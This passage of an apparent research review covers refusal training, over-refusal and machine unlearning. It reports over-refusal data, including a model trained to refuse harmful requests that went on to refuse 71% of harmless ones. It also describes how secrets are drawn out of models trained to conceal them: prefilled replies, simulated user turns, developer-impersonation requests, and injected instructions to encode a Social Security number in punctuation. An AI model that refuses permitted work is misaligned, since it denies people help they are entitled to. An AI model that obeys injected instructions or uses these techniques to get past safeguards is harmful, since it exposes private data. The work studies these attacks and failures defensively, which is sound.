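Refusal training can also make a model react to the wrong features of a request. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines refusal triggers as the harmless parts of a harmful training request that the model learns to associate with refusal. One example is a request for help with a video of fake customer testimonials. The fakery is harmful, but the request also includes the phrase "Can you help me" and the ordinary task of making a video. A model trained to refuse the whole request may start refusing other requests that share those harmless parts.

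Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harm from each harmful training request and keep everything else. A version of Llama 3 8B without safety training refused only 4% of these harmless requests. After they trained it to refuse the harmful originals, with ordinary conversations mixed in, it refused 71% of the harmless ones. They then reworded the harmless requests in three steps, moving further from the original each time, and the model refused 71%, 64% and 45% of them.

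Refusals therefore became less common as the wording moved away from the training data. If the same happens with harmful requests, it would help explain the past-tense result. However, the last step also removed details from the requests, which may account for some of the drop in refusals.

The remedy was to train the model to answer the harmless versions. When 248 of these replaced about 22,000 ordinary examples, the model's refusal rate fell from 96% to 1% on school mathematics problems and from 96% to 56% on harmless requests about sensitive topics. But its compliance with harmful requests in one test set rose from 1% to 8%. The paper states that refusals of harmless requests fell below their level before safety training, but its figures for this model show that refusals remained above that level on all five test sets.

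*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) changes the training replies instead of the requests. Models refused fewer harmless requests that look harmful when trained on replies that gave reasons for declining but left out stock refusal phrases.

Changing a single word can affect whether a model refuses. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) measured how strongly individual words push eight open models, the largest with 27 billion weights, towards refusal. Replacing the strongest of these words with a harmless-sounding synonym cut refusals of harmless requests by 5 to 29 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 points for a neutral word. Adding one unrelated word associated with harm raised refusals by 10 to 49 points, and one model refused more often even when it could identify the word that did not belong.

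The same kind of replacement cut refusals of harmful requests by 8 to 23 points. But an automated harmfulness score for the replies rose by at most 0.04, so many of the extra answers may have contained little dangerous content. For about a quarter of the harmful requests, no harmless-sounding synonym existed. These models' refusals therefore depend partly on wording, though most held when a word was changed.

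Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, found that models can accept one wording of a harmless request but refuse a close paraphrase. Refusal rates on about 10,000 harmless requests ranged from 2% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62% for Llama 2 13B. The paraphrases only had to pass a fairly loose similarity test, so some of the inconsistency may reflect real differences in meaning.

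### What would the answer hand over?

Changing what a request asks for can affect refusals more than changing its words. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) collected requests from public benchmarks that six commercial models sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Most asked for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. Jordan had 265 of them rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic, then sent each new version four times. The model answered 263 of the new versions every time. If the rewriting had made no difference, it would have answered only about 29 of them every time.

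Jordan used borderline requests and left out the most clearly harmful prompts, so the result does not show that a model will explain anything it is asked about. A model that explains how a type of fraud works but won't write the fraudulent message may be doing what its developer intended, so the result also does not show that the refusals failed.

The experiment also lacked a control that changed the wording but still asked for usable content, so some of the effect could come from the rewording itself. The study that replaced single words suggests that rewording alone has a smaller effect, but it used different models and requests.

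A model's previous refusal also affects whether it answers. In another experiment, Jordan asked models for a critical opinion about a type of institution, either directly or after they had refused a more extreme version of the same question. Claude Opus 5 answered 29% of the time when asked directly and 66% after refusing the extreme version, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 25% to 2%. Asking again in the same conversation is therefore a different test from asking in a new one, and testers should report which they used.

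### What carries over to withheld facts?

Refusal training may generalise less well to questions that describe a withheld entity than to reworded harmful requests. The type of content in a harmful request is usually still recognisable as harmful after rewording, whereas the particular facts withheld about an entity can look innocent. A model has no reason to refuse "Who is the spouse of the author of *The Shining*?" unless it works out that the author is Stephen King and has learned not to discuss him. The answer should be easier to detect than harmful content, though, because a filter can search for "Tabitha King".

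An 88% success rate on harmful requests does not mean that rewording would elicit 88% of the withheld facts about a person. Using the past tense probably matters little for such facts, since "Whom did Stephen King marry?" is already an ordinary way to ask. A developer also cannot rely on the difference between explaining and helping, because any correct answer about the marriage reveals the fact.

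It is reasonable to infer that a model trained to refuse direct questions about King may still answer kinds of questions that its training didn't include. Adding those kinds should help, but would probably also make the model refuse harmless questions that resemble them, much as the model unlearned with RMU failed on harmless questions containing the word "Challenger".

Equal numbers of tries are just as necessary here. When Peleg and colleagues counted leaks to direct and indirect questions together, each fact had about twice as many chances to leak as with direct questions alone. That could explain some of the increase for NPO, but it can hardly explain the much larger increase for RMU.

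*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that refusals to discuss political figures vary with the language of the question and the figure's country of birth. For example, the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian. Some apparent refusals occurred only because the model did not know the person.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) uses a better control. It gave four Chinese models requests about collective action that were identical except for whether they referred to China, another country or something fictional, so any difference in refusals should come from the name rather than the type of content. The study also found that 23% of answers to political requests in Chinese avoided helping without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English, so a count of explicit refusals would miss much of the withholding. Swapping names does not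 show whether a model would answer a question that described the entity without naming it. Models trained to hide one specific secret are a closer match for that case.

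## Can a model trained to keep a secret be questioned around it?

A model can refuse every direct question about a secret and still reveal it when answering other questions, especially if it uses the secret to answer them. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (October 2025), researchers built three kinds of model that act on information they were trained to hide.

The first model plays a guessing game like Taboo, in which players describe a word without saying it. The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, on 300 conversations containing hints about one word, such as "gold", and 150 in which the model refuses to say it. The word never appears in the training data, so the model has to infer it. One of the hints for "gold" is that its chemical symbol matches Australia's country code.

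The second, based on Llama 3.3 70B, receives prompts that each contain an ordinary question and a hidden instruction written in Base64, a standard text encoding. The model learned to obey the instruction, for example by answering in the style of a telegram, but never to reveal it.

The third model, also based on Gemma 2 9B, gives answers that suit a user of one gender but denies knowing the user's gender. When someone asks how much iron they need each day, the version that assumes a female user recommends 18 milligrams, and the version that assumes a male user recommends 8. Each version assumes the same gender for every user, so the assumption isn't based on information about the person asking.

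### Direct and ordinary questions

To measure how much the models gave away, the researchers had a smaller model, the auditor, guess the secret from a single question and answer. They told it what kind of secret to look for. Direct questions were demands for the secret, often with a trick such as claiming to be a developer. Ordinary questions were requests for a hint in the word game, or questions about everyday subjects such as clouds and posture.

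| Secret | Measure | Direct questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word | Correct guesses | 1.1% | 42.1% |
| A hidden instruction | Similarity of the best of five guesses, out of 100 | 13.4 | 23.7 |
| The user's gender | Correct guesses, where chance is 50% | 50.5% | 51.8% |

The word was easy to guess from hints, but the model is designed to give hints. The hidden instruction was harder to guess, probably because the auditor had to state a whole instruction. It was also not very well hidden, since anyone who sees the prompt can decode Base64. The researchers deliberately chose an auditor that could not decode it.

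The gender result mostly reflects the choice of questions, not successful secrecy. The researchers picked ordinary questions for which the user's gender rarely matters, such as how to sit at a desk. In a separate test, they gave the model 400 two-choice questions whose right answer depends on gender, including one about iron. The model did about as well as an unaltered Gemma that had been told the user's gender. An indirect question on a subject where gender matters would therefore usually reveal the secret.

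### Why behaviour gives a secret away

Suppose that a model that assumes the user is a woman recommends 18 milligrams of iron in 90% of its answers, and one that assumes a man does so in 5%. These numbers are invented. If the two models are equally likely to begin with, a single recommendation of 18 milligrams makes it 95% likely that the model assumes a woman:

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05) ≈ 0.95

Further answers add evidence. A refusal adds none because both models refuse in the same way, so the auditor did no better than chance on direct questions about gender. A secret is safe from this kind of inference only if it does not affect any answer the questioner can see, which is impossible when the model has to use the secret.

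Measurements of the word-game model's internal activity fit this account. An auditor that also received words read from this activity guessed the secret word about 85% of the time when the model was giving a hint, but at most 4% of the time when someone had demanded the word. The researchers suggest that a model does not need to recall its secret to refuse.

### The earlier version of the word game

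Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, had tested the game in May 2025 with 20 models, each hiding a different word. These are the results when each method had ten attempts per model:

| Method | Models whose word came out at least once | Correct attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking plainly for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial requests written by another model | 17.5% | 2.4% |
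| Asking for hints and having another model guess | 95% | 54.5% |

The number of attempts might explain the difference in some studies of reworded harmful requests, but it cannot here. However, Cywiński and colleagues play down the 95% because guessing from hints is unlikely to work on a model that is actively concealing something more complex, such as a goal.

### Other ways to get at the secret

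Two methods worked far better than questions in the October study. In the first, the questioner writes the opening of the model's reply, so the model continues a disclosure that has already begun. In the second, the model writes the user's side of the conversation, where its secrecy training may not apply. Both methods scored above 95 on the hidden instruction and on gender, but neither is possible in an ordinary chat window.

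Neither worked well on the word game, where they reached only 4% and 7%. The model often named a wrong word, apparently because training had suppressed the English word itself. Asking for the word in another language did not help on its own, but it worked much more often when the model's reply was also started for it. Unlearned models fail in a similar way when the language or script changes.

### Secrets the model is not supposed to use

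A developer who gives an assistant a customer's PIN and tells it to keep the number private wants the PIN to have no effect on unrelated answers. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tested whether it has one anyway. They define leakage through a guessing game:

1. A challenger gives the model a context, c, that contains private information.
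2. An attacker sends the model k permitted prompts and reads the responses.
3. The attacker guesses whether some statement about c is true, and wins if the guess is right.

Before the game, the attacker can practise on the same model with invented secrets, to learn how each one changes the responses. The best strategy is to calculate, for each possible answer b, how probable all the responses r would be if b were correct:

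L(b) = P(r₁ | p₁, b) × … × P(rₖ | pₖ, b)

Here p₁ to pₖ are the prompts. The attacker chooses the b with the higher L(b). This extends the reasoning about iron to many answers. If the secret is a number, the attacker guesses each digit instead of answering yes or no.

Fairoze and colleagues told eight commercial models to protect a random number. In 160 direct requests, 20 per model, none revealed it. The researchers then made harmless requests, such as asking for a list of random numbers, and trained small models to work out the secret from the responses. The best results across prompts and decoding methods were:

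| Secret | Chance of a lucky guess | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Four digits | 0.01% | 82% | 44% |

With eight digits, the best method recovered 41% of the individual digits from Gemini, compared with 10% by chance. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano leaked much less, and leaked nothing measurable with four or more digits.

The likely cause is that the models avoid writing the number they are protecting. In 1,000 truly random two-digit numbers, the chance that a particular one never appears is about 0.004%, so a missing 42 would stand out. Fairoze and colleagues measure this avoidance, which they call suppression, as

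1 − (how often the model writes the secret / how often it would by chance)

A score of 1 means the secret never appears. Models that suppressed more generally leaked more, although this pattern mainly reflects the difference between the leaky models and the resistant ones. GPT-5.4 suppressed slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6 but leaked less. Better evidence comes from contexts that contained several numbers, where the attacker could recover the protected number but did no better than chance on the others.

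Stronger instructions to keep a secret could make models leak more. The attacker did no better than chance on Claude Opus 4.6 when the model was given a one-line request for privacy, but recovered 64% of the digits when it was given a long, emphatic confidentiality policy. GPT-5.4 behaved similarly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily regardless of the wording.

The attack works only if the attacker knows how long the number is and the instruction specifies which value to protect. Open-ended requests, such as one for a recipe, revealed almost nothing about the digits.

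Secret words can affect open-ended writing, though. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models told not to reveal a word tended to write stories that pointed towards it. With "lighthouse" as the secret, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. When models were told to actively hide the word, their stories pointed away from it. With "patience" as the secret, the main character smashed a plate and drove off at high speed. Guesses of the secret word based on these stories were right less often than chance, so reversing the guesses recovered most of the information.

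The evidence on ordinary personal information is weaker. Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections of 15 memories about one user and tried to tell from its routine answers which memories it had been given. Their figures imply that they flagged as present 64% of the memories it had and 32% of those it did not. This is better than chance but too unreliable to establish any fact about a user.

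An attacker who can insert instructions into an assistant's input does much better. Fairoze and colleagues instructed models to encode a US Social Security number in their punctuation, and recovered all nine digits in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude also wrote the number openly in 69 of its 70 trials, so the encoding was rarely needed to get the number from that model.

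### Blocked names in ChatGPT

In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when certain names came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes this to a hard-coded filter on the output and lists five names that were still blocked. The filter did not affect OpenAI's developer interface, so the underlying model could still write the names.

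One of the five was Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, who described his own tests in an article reprinted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025). He asked who had founded the center, a question that does not contain his name. ChatGPT named two of his co-founders but left him out. When he pressed it, it started again and then stopped. ChatGPT responded normally if it included his middle initial or if he told it to substitute another word for his name.

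The block also stopped some disguised requests. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that ChatGPT still failed when a user spelled the name backwards and asked it to read the letters from right to left. This is consistent with a filter on the output, since a correct answer would contain the name in its usual form.

ChatGPT's filter therefore stopped answers that contained the exact name, even when the question was indirect, but it could not protect facts about a person if the answer referred to him in another way. An interruption could also reveal a name, since someone who knew the list of blocked names could guess from a cut-off answer about the center's founders that the missing one was Zittrain.

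Zittrain had not asked for the block on his name. OpenAI told him that it might block a name because of a privacy request or because the model kept generating false claims about the person, so the block was not necessarily meant to hide a true fact.

### Politically censored models

Censored models from Chinese developers are a closer parallel to models with secrets in their weights. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often refused or gave false answers, but sometimes answered truthfully.

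Indirect questioning worked well when the researchers showed each model one of its own answers as if another model had written it, and asked whether the answer was accurate. The Qwen3 models identified false answers almost as reliably as GPT-4.1 mini, which does not censor these subjects. This method can expose a false answer without revealing the correct one.

After further training on honest answers about unrelated subjects, the smaller Qwen3 model gave 73% of the known facts across ten answers to each question, up from 26%. The training data contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the facts must already have been in the weights. The researchers favoured questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones they always refused, so the 26% is not a typical leak rate for censored subjects.

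Changing the language of a question can also change what a censored system reveals. In January 2025, the German broadcaster DW asked DeepSeek's chatbot about the "reeducation camps" in Xinjiang. The chatbot called them vocational training centres in Chinese, but at first gave a detailed answer in English that mentioned mass detention. This is a single comparison, but it is consistent with the larger studies of unlearning and translation.

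### How far do built models represent deployed ones?

Only some results from the deliberately built models carry over to the Qwen3 models. Starting the model's reply for it also drew more facts out of the larger Qwen3 model. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation scored above 96 on two of the built models, so a tester going by those results would have chosen it, but it made both Qwen3 models less honest than simply asking them. The smaller one tended to stop after a few words, and the larger one usually went on to give a censored answer.

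Small training sets can also leave traces that make a secret unusually easy to find. In an early draft of the October study, methods that read the word-game model's internal activity worked unrealistically well, so the researchers added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data to remove the bias. Each secret still came from a single round of fine-tuning, and the researchers expect that secrets acquired through longer training could be more spread out in the network and harder to extract.

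Any such quirks can also affect later work, because other researchers reuse the same models. *Activation Oracles* (2025) uses all three designs to test a new way of reading a model's internal activity, and *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits With Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (2026) uses the hidden-instruction and gender designs.

Models built to keep a secret need it to perform their task, which is their biggest difference from models that withhold a fact. A model doesn't need to use Stephen King's marriage to answer questions about posture or the weather, so those answers should reveal nothing about it. However, suppressing the fact could create a trace where there was none, since Yang and colleagues found that unlearning can affect other questions with the same answer. No one has tested whether the withheld fact could be inferred from such a change.

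## What would count as robust withholding, and how could it be tested?

A model withholds a fact robustly if nobody can get it to reveal the fact by asking, however they word the question and however often they try, and it still answers questions about everything else. Most tests of unlearning and refusal check only part of this.

### A definition in steps

At a minimum, a model that withholds Stephen King's marriage must not answer "Tabitha King" when someone asks directly who his spouse is. Each further requirement makes the standard stricter:

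1. The fact stays hidden when someone rewords the question, uses an alias, or asks in another language or script.
2. It stays hidden when someone names Tabitha King and asks for her husband.
3. It stays hidden when the question describes King or reaches him through a chain of other facts.
4. The model does not reveal it in any reasoning that the user can read.
5. All of this still holds after many tries.
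6. The model keeps the facts that nobody asked it to withhold, such as who wrote *The Shining*.

The first five can be put into one formula. Let ℓ(q) be the probability that a single response to question q, including any visible reasoning, reveals the fact. If someone asks k questions in separate conversations, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − ℓ(q₁)) × … × (1 − ℓ(qₖ))

Withholding is robust up to k tries if, for every possible set of k questions, the chance that at least one answer reveals the fact stays below a chosen limit. The worst set repeats the most revealing question k times, so one bad wording is enough for the model to fail. The limit usually can't be zero, because even a model that never learned the fact may guess it.

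Qian and colleagues set a stricter standard for what they call leak-resistant unlearning. The fact must stay inaccessible across different kinds of reasoning, and even after attempts to recover it, such as storing the weights at lower precision. The second condition matters most when a developer releases the weights, since users of a hosted chatbot can only ask questions.

### Why the worst case matters more than the average

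Suppose a tester asks two models about 100 withheld facts, using 15 wordings for each fact. The first model reveals seven of the facts under every wording and never reveals the other 93. The second reveals each fact under exactly one wording. Both models leak in about 7% of their answers, but someone who tries all 15 wordings gets seven facts from the first model and all 100 from the second.

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, therefore count a fact as forgotten only if no variant of the question gets the model to give it, a rule that SUITE later adopted. They argue that privacy law calls for this strictness, because a right to be forgotten means that nobody can recover the information. Counting a fact as known if the model gave it in any of many variants, rather than in answer to a single question, raised the measured share of known facts by up to 43% for unlearned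 models and by 31% for the unaltered model. Much of the increase therefore probably came from having more chances to answer rather than from failed unlearning.

Worst-case scoring also magnifies mistakes by the judge. If a judge wrongly reports a leak in 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly fail 26% of forgotten facts when it checks 30 answers for each. On 360 questions, Singh and colleagues found that an AI judge agreed with human judgments far better than a measure of word overlap did.

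For facts a model should keep, averaging scores across wordings makes more sense than taking the worst one. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) calls worst-case scoring too pessimistic for these facts, because a new wording can lead a model to an equally valid answer that differs from the reference. Unaltered models would also fail a worst-case test. In experiments by Peleg and colleagues, the original Llama 3.2 3B answered only 51% of the questions about facts to keep.

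However, an average can hide damage to knowledge close to the withheld topic. The RMU model that failed every harmless question about the shuttle Challenger still answered 47% of all the questions about facts it was meant to keep. Testers should therefore report separate averages for closely related and distant facts.

### What repeated tries reveal

If each try has an independent 5% chance of revealing a fact, the chance of at least one leak in 16 tries is

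1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%

Real models often leak less than this. In an informal audit of LUNAR, an unlearning method that steers a model's internal activity towards "I don't know" responses, the model leaked about 5% of the withheld answers in one try and about 30% within 16 tries. So either the tries weren't independent, or some facts were more likely to leak than others, or both.

The likely explanation is that some facts were much easier to elicit than others. If a third of the facts leaked on 15% of tries and the rest never leaked, one try per fact would still reveal 5% of them on average, but 16 tries would reveal only 31%. Each fact in the leaky third would have a 93% chance of leaking within 16 tries, so a developer can't tell from the average leak rate which people remain exposed.

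Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure how leaks grow with the number of tries. For a score that is simply leak or no leak, they collect n answers to a question, count the c answers that leak, and estimate the chance of at least one leak in k tries as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The formula averages over every possible set of k answers, which gives a steadier estimate than drawing one set. They collected 200 answers per question from a small Llama model about the fictional authors that Maini and colleagues created, and had another model check whether each answer implied the withheld answer.

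| Model | 1 try | 16 tries | 128 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on every author | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Never trained on the withheld authors | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| Unlearned with LoUK, another method | 4.9% | 28.8% | 60.2% |

The model that never saw the withheld authors still produced 62% of the answers within 128 tries, through lucky guesses and perhaps some scoring errors, so a guessing baseline matters even more with many tries. NPO's result is only 4 points above this baseline on one try and 12 points above it on 128, which makes it less alarming than it looks without the baseline.

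LoUK appears to leak almost nothing on one try and ends up close to the baseline after 128 tries. It could still have revealed some real facts while suppressing ordinary guesses about others. Comparing LoUK with the baseline model question by question would help to show whether this happened.

Reisizadeh and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's results. On the curve fitted for NPO, each doubling of the number of tries cuts the share of answers still hidden by about 14%, so leaks keep increasing, but more and more slowly.

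The results also depend on how the model picks each word. When it chose only from the few most probable words, more tries barely increased leaks. A developer can impose that setting on a hosted model, but anyone who runs the model themselves can change it. Tests should therefore use the most revealing settings available to users.

### How much can a clean test prove?

Suppose a tester picks 25 withheld facts at random and finds no leaks. The 95% upper bound on the share of all withheld facts that would leak under the same test is

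1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 11%

If the true share were higher than that, a result with no leaks would occur less than 5% of the time. The 14% given earlier for SUITE is the upper end of a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider. To bring the bound below 1%, the tester would need 299 facts with no leaks. Fifteen wordings of one fact still test only one fact. Facts about the same event may also leak or stay hidden together, even if there are 25 of them.

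Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, apply the same kind of bound to repeated answers to one question. It can be extended to future tries. If n answers contain no leak, the upper bound on the chance of at least one leak in k more tries is

1 − 0.05^(k/n)

After 100 answers without a leak, the chance of at least one leak in the next 100 could still be as high as 95% (at 95% confidence), so the test provides almost no assurance. Getting that upper bound below 10% would take about 2,850 answers without a leak. An auditor therefore needs to make many more attempts than the person they are guarding against.

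These bounds hold only for the kind of question the tester sampled. Someone who wants a fact will look for a kind the tester missed, and asking more questions of the sampled kind doesn't test for that. SUITE partly addresses this by keeping indirect questions out of its training data, so a model has to withhold facts when asked a type of question it was never trained to resist.

### Is a retrained model the right standard?

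Much of the field defines successful unlearning as matching a model retrained without the withheld facts. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, argue that many unlearning methods cannot guarantee this because developers train models in stages, and the order of the stages affects what unlearning does. They define retrain equivalence as an average squared difference of at most ε between the two models' predictions on test data.

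Their proof uses a simple linear model. Two copies learn the same data in opposite orders, so they end up with slightly different weights. Both then unlearn the same facts by gradient ascent. Each step enlarges the part of the difference that affects those facts, and after enough steps the average squared difference between the copies' predictions is at least

c(1 + ρ)²ᵗ

where t is the number of steps, and c and ρ are positive numbers that depend on the data and the training. If ρ were 0.1, for example, this lower bound would grow about 14,000-fold in 50 steps. Once the copies are far enough apart, they cannot both be within ε of the same retrained model.

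Yu and colleagues then tested five language models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They put copies of each model through the same four training stages, changing only the position of the stage to be unlearned. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when that stage came last. For some models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics scores differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order of the stages.

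Training order can also affect whether unlearning carries over to a new wording. In a separate experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, researchers taught a model two wordings of the same unsafe answer and had it unlearn one. The other wording also became unlikely in only two of the six training orders. Unlearning that carries over to new wordings in one model may therefore not do so in another that learned the same data in a different order.

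The impossibility result covers only methods that use the forget set alone, so it doesn't apply to methods such as gradient difference, which also train on a retain set. The proof is for linear models. The experiments show that language models with different training histories diverge, but they don't measure how far each model is from one retrained without the forget set.

Another reason to doubt the standard is that a retrained model can still deduce some withheld facts from its remaining training data. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* also questions whether retraining protects the removed data when people can still query the older model, because comparing the two models' outputs can help them extract that data.

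A retrained model therefore seems more useful as a baseline for guessing than as a standard every unlearned model must meet. Its lack of any special reaction to the people it was never trained on is still worth copying.

### When a refusal reveals the target

Target leakage occurs when a model reveals which fact it is withholding without revealing the fact itself. For example, if a model says whom every other famous novelist married but refuses to answer for King, anyone who compares the answers can tell that someone wanted his marriage withheld.

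For some secrets, even revealing which topic a model withholds can give away sensitive information. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical assistant that has unlearned the connection between a patient and HIV treatment. An unusual refusal to answer a question about that patient and that treatment could reveal the connection.

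Their study tested whether an outsider could discover such targets using only the model's text responses and a collection of questions about facts the model was supposed to keep. The tests covered three models, three benchmarks and three unlearning methods (DPO, NPO and LUNAR). In the main experiment, the outsider identified the withheld person or pair of entities in every run and, on average, worked out 86% to 95% of the withheld questions, depending on the benchmark.

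The target remained exposed even when the answer was better hidden. The table gives the results for NPO. Answer overlap is the share of the withheld answer's wording that the model still produced.

| Benchmark | Answer overlap | Withheld questions reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| PISTOL | 0% | 96.1% |
| DUSK | 3.1% | 91.7% |
| TOFU | 9.2% | 95.2% |

On PISTOL, the model would get a perfect score for forgetting on an ordinary test, even though an outsider could work out nearly everything it had been trained to forget.

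The task was easier than finding one withheld person among everyone a real model knows about, because the outsider chose from 24 to 223 names that always included the right one. However, someone who already suspects a particular person has a much shorter list to check. Roughly a third or more of the reconstructed questions were wrong, and an AI judge counted a question as recovered if it covered the same topic as a real one. When the model had unlearned two people, the method still ranked both at the top but sometimes misjudged how many there were.

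Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* that inferring what a developer removed can expose sensitive training data and the developer's internal policies, even if nobody can retrieve the removed knowledge. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) report in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* that unlearning leaves detectable traces even in answers to unrelated prompts. Such a trace can show that someone altered the model without showing whom the change concerned.

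If a model refuses only questions about the withheld information, its refusals reveal what it is withholding. Making it refuse more broadly is a poor remedy, because this makes the model less useful and may still leave a visible boundary around the refused topics. Au and colleagues propose a standard they call behavioural indistinguishability, which requires that an outside observer cannot reliably tell from the model's responses whether a question concerns something it has unlearned. They did not build or test a defence that meets this standard.

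A tester could check whether responses reveal that information is being withheld by showing an observer responses about withheld people and comparable people, and measuring whether the observer can tell the two sets apart better than chance. The choice of comparison matters because "I don't know" is an ordinary answer about a private person on whom the model has little information, but a suspicious one about King from a model that can list his novels. An invented spouse would attract less attention than a refusal, but the model would be spreading a falsehood about a real person.

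### Harmless answers that add up

The definition so far counts a leak only when a single response reveals the fact, but someone may also piece it together from several answers that each seem harmless. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose measuring what the questioner learns instead of whether any one answer is forbidden. If p₀ is the questioner's confidence in the withheld answer beforehand and p₁ is their confidence afterwards, the leakage is

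p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

With natural logarithms, leakage is about 1.98 when the questioner's confidence in an answer rises from 10% to 90%. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but gives only 0.02, because the questioner still thinks the answer is unlikely. The measure also does not count what the questioner already knew as leakage.

A developer would then limit the expected leakage from a single response to some small amount ε. This limit must hold for any question and for any beliefs the questioner might start with. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the expected leakage from k responses is at most

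kε + extra terms for dependence between the responses

The extra terms disappear if the responses are independent of one another given the fact being sought, but they can matter a great deal otherwise. Suppose one answer contains a random number and a second contains a secret number plus that random number. If the random number is drawn from a wide enough range, neither answer alone reveals much about the secret, but subtracting the first from the second gives it exactly.

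Even without such dependence, the limit for each response has to shrink as the number of questions grows. One safeguard in the paper gives the model's real response with probability t and an empty one otherwise, where

t = ε / (largest expected leakage from one unprotected response)

or 1 if the fraction is larger than that. Suppose the largest leakage is 0.5 and the developer wants a total of at most 0.1. If people can ask only one question, the model can respond 20% of the time. If they can ask 20 independent ones, ε falls to 0.005 and the model can respond only 1% of the time. An honest user who gets no value from an empty response loses the same share of the model's usefulness.

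That drawback applies to a crude safeguard that drops responses at random, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove that under any safeguard that meets the leakage bound, an honest user can learn at most ε plus an amount that depends partly on how much their question differs from the withheld one. The trade-off is therefore mild for unrelated questions and severe when honest users need the information the developer is trying to hide. Withholding information about King's marriage should barely affect most users, but withholding knowledge of dangerous chemistry could affect many students.

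There is some evidence that harmless-looking answers can together reveal withheld information. In an experiment with questions from the WMDP benchmark, two smaller models gained more information from a larger one through such answers than through a standard jailbreak, a prompt meant to break its safeguards. They gained more in all four comparisons, although one of the differences could easily have been due to chance.

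The theory is hard to turn into a test because calculating the worst case would require checking every possible question and every belief a questioner might hold, which nobody can do for a real language model. The limit on k also assumes that the developer can count one person's questions, even if that person uses several accounts.

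## Which methods come closest, and what do they cost?

JensUn++ and CURE have the strongest published results against people who can only ask the model questions. JensUn++ changes the model's weights, and CURE checks each answer before the user sees it. Leaving the information out of the pretraining data protects better against people who can retrain the model, but a developer has to decide to do this before training begins.

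Most of the evidence comes from small models and a few topics. The results for JensUn++ and for ERUF, MUNCH and CURE, which are explained below, come from the methods' own developers.

| Defence | Where it acts | Largest model tested | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUITE's training questions | Unlearning data | 3 billion weights | The Challenger disaster |
| JensUn++ | Unlearning procedure | 9 billion | Four topics, 25 facts each |
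| ERUF | The model's internal representation of a person | 32 billion | Well-known people |
| MUNCH | Around the model | 8 billion | Up to 1,046 facts from Wikidata |
| CURE | Around the model | 8 billion | 20 fictional authors and some multiple-choice subjects |
| Filtering | Pretraining data | 6.9 billion | Biology with possible weapons uses |

Outside tests matter here, because SUITE exposed leaks in RMU that its developers' own tests had missed.

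### Unlearning with more kinds of question

Peleg and colleagues repeated their Challenger experiment, replacing the older kind of training data with SUITE's. The new data add reverse questions and cover a wider range of knowledge the model should keep, including facts about the shuttle itself and answers to harmless questions phrased like the ones it should forget. Neither dataset contains indirect questions.

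In this table, a fact counts as leaked if any direct, indirect or reverse question elicits it. The unaltered model leaked all 25 facts and correctly answered 51.1% of the questions about facts to keep.

| Method | Leaked, older data | Leaked, SUITE data | Facts kept, older data | Facts kept, SUITE data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 96% | 12% | 40.8% | 39.8% |
| PDU | 92% | 36% | 39.5% | 46.8% |
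| Gradient difference | 16% | 4% | 23.8% | 45.2% |
| JensUn | 12% | 0% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| RMU | 100% | 100% | 46.9% | 49.8% |

Most of the gain for NPO came on reverse questions, where leaks fell from 92% to zero. The effect on indirect questions was smaller, but every method that had room to improve did so. The number of facts that leaked on indirect but not direct questions fell from three to one for NPO, from three to none for gradient difference, from three to two for PDU and from 19 to 15 for RMU.

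Even with RMU at the strongest setting tested, the model leaked 76% of the facts, and its score on general knowledge fell from 58% to 23.5%, about what guessing would give.

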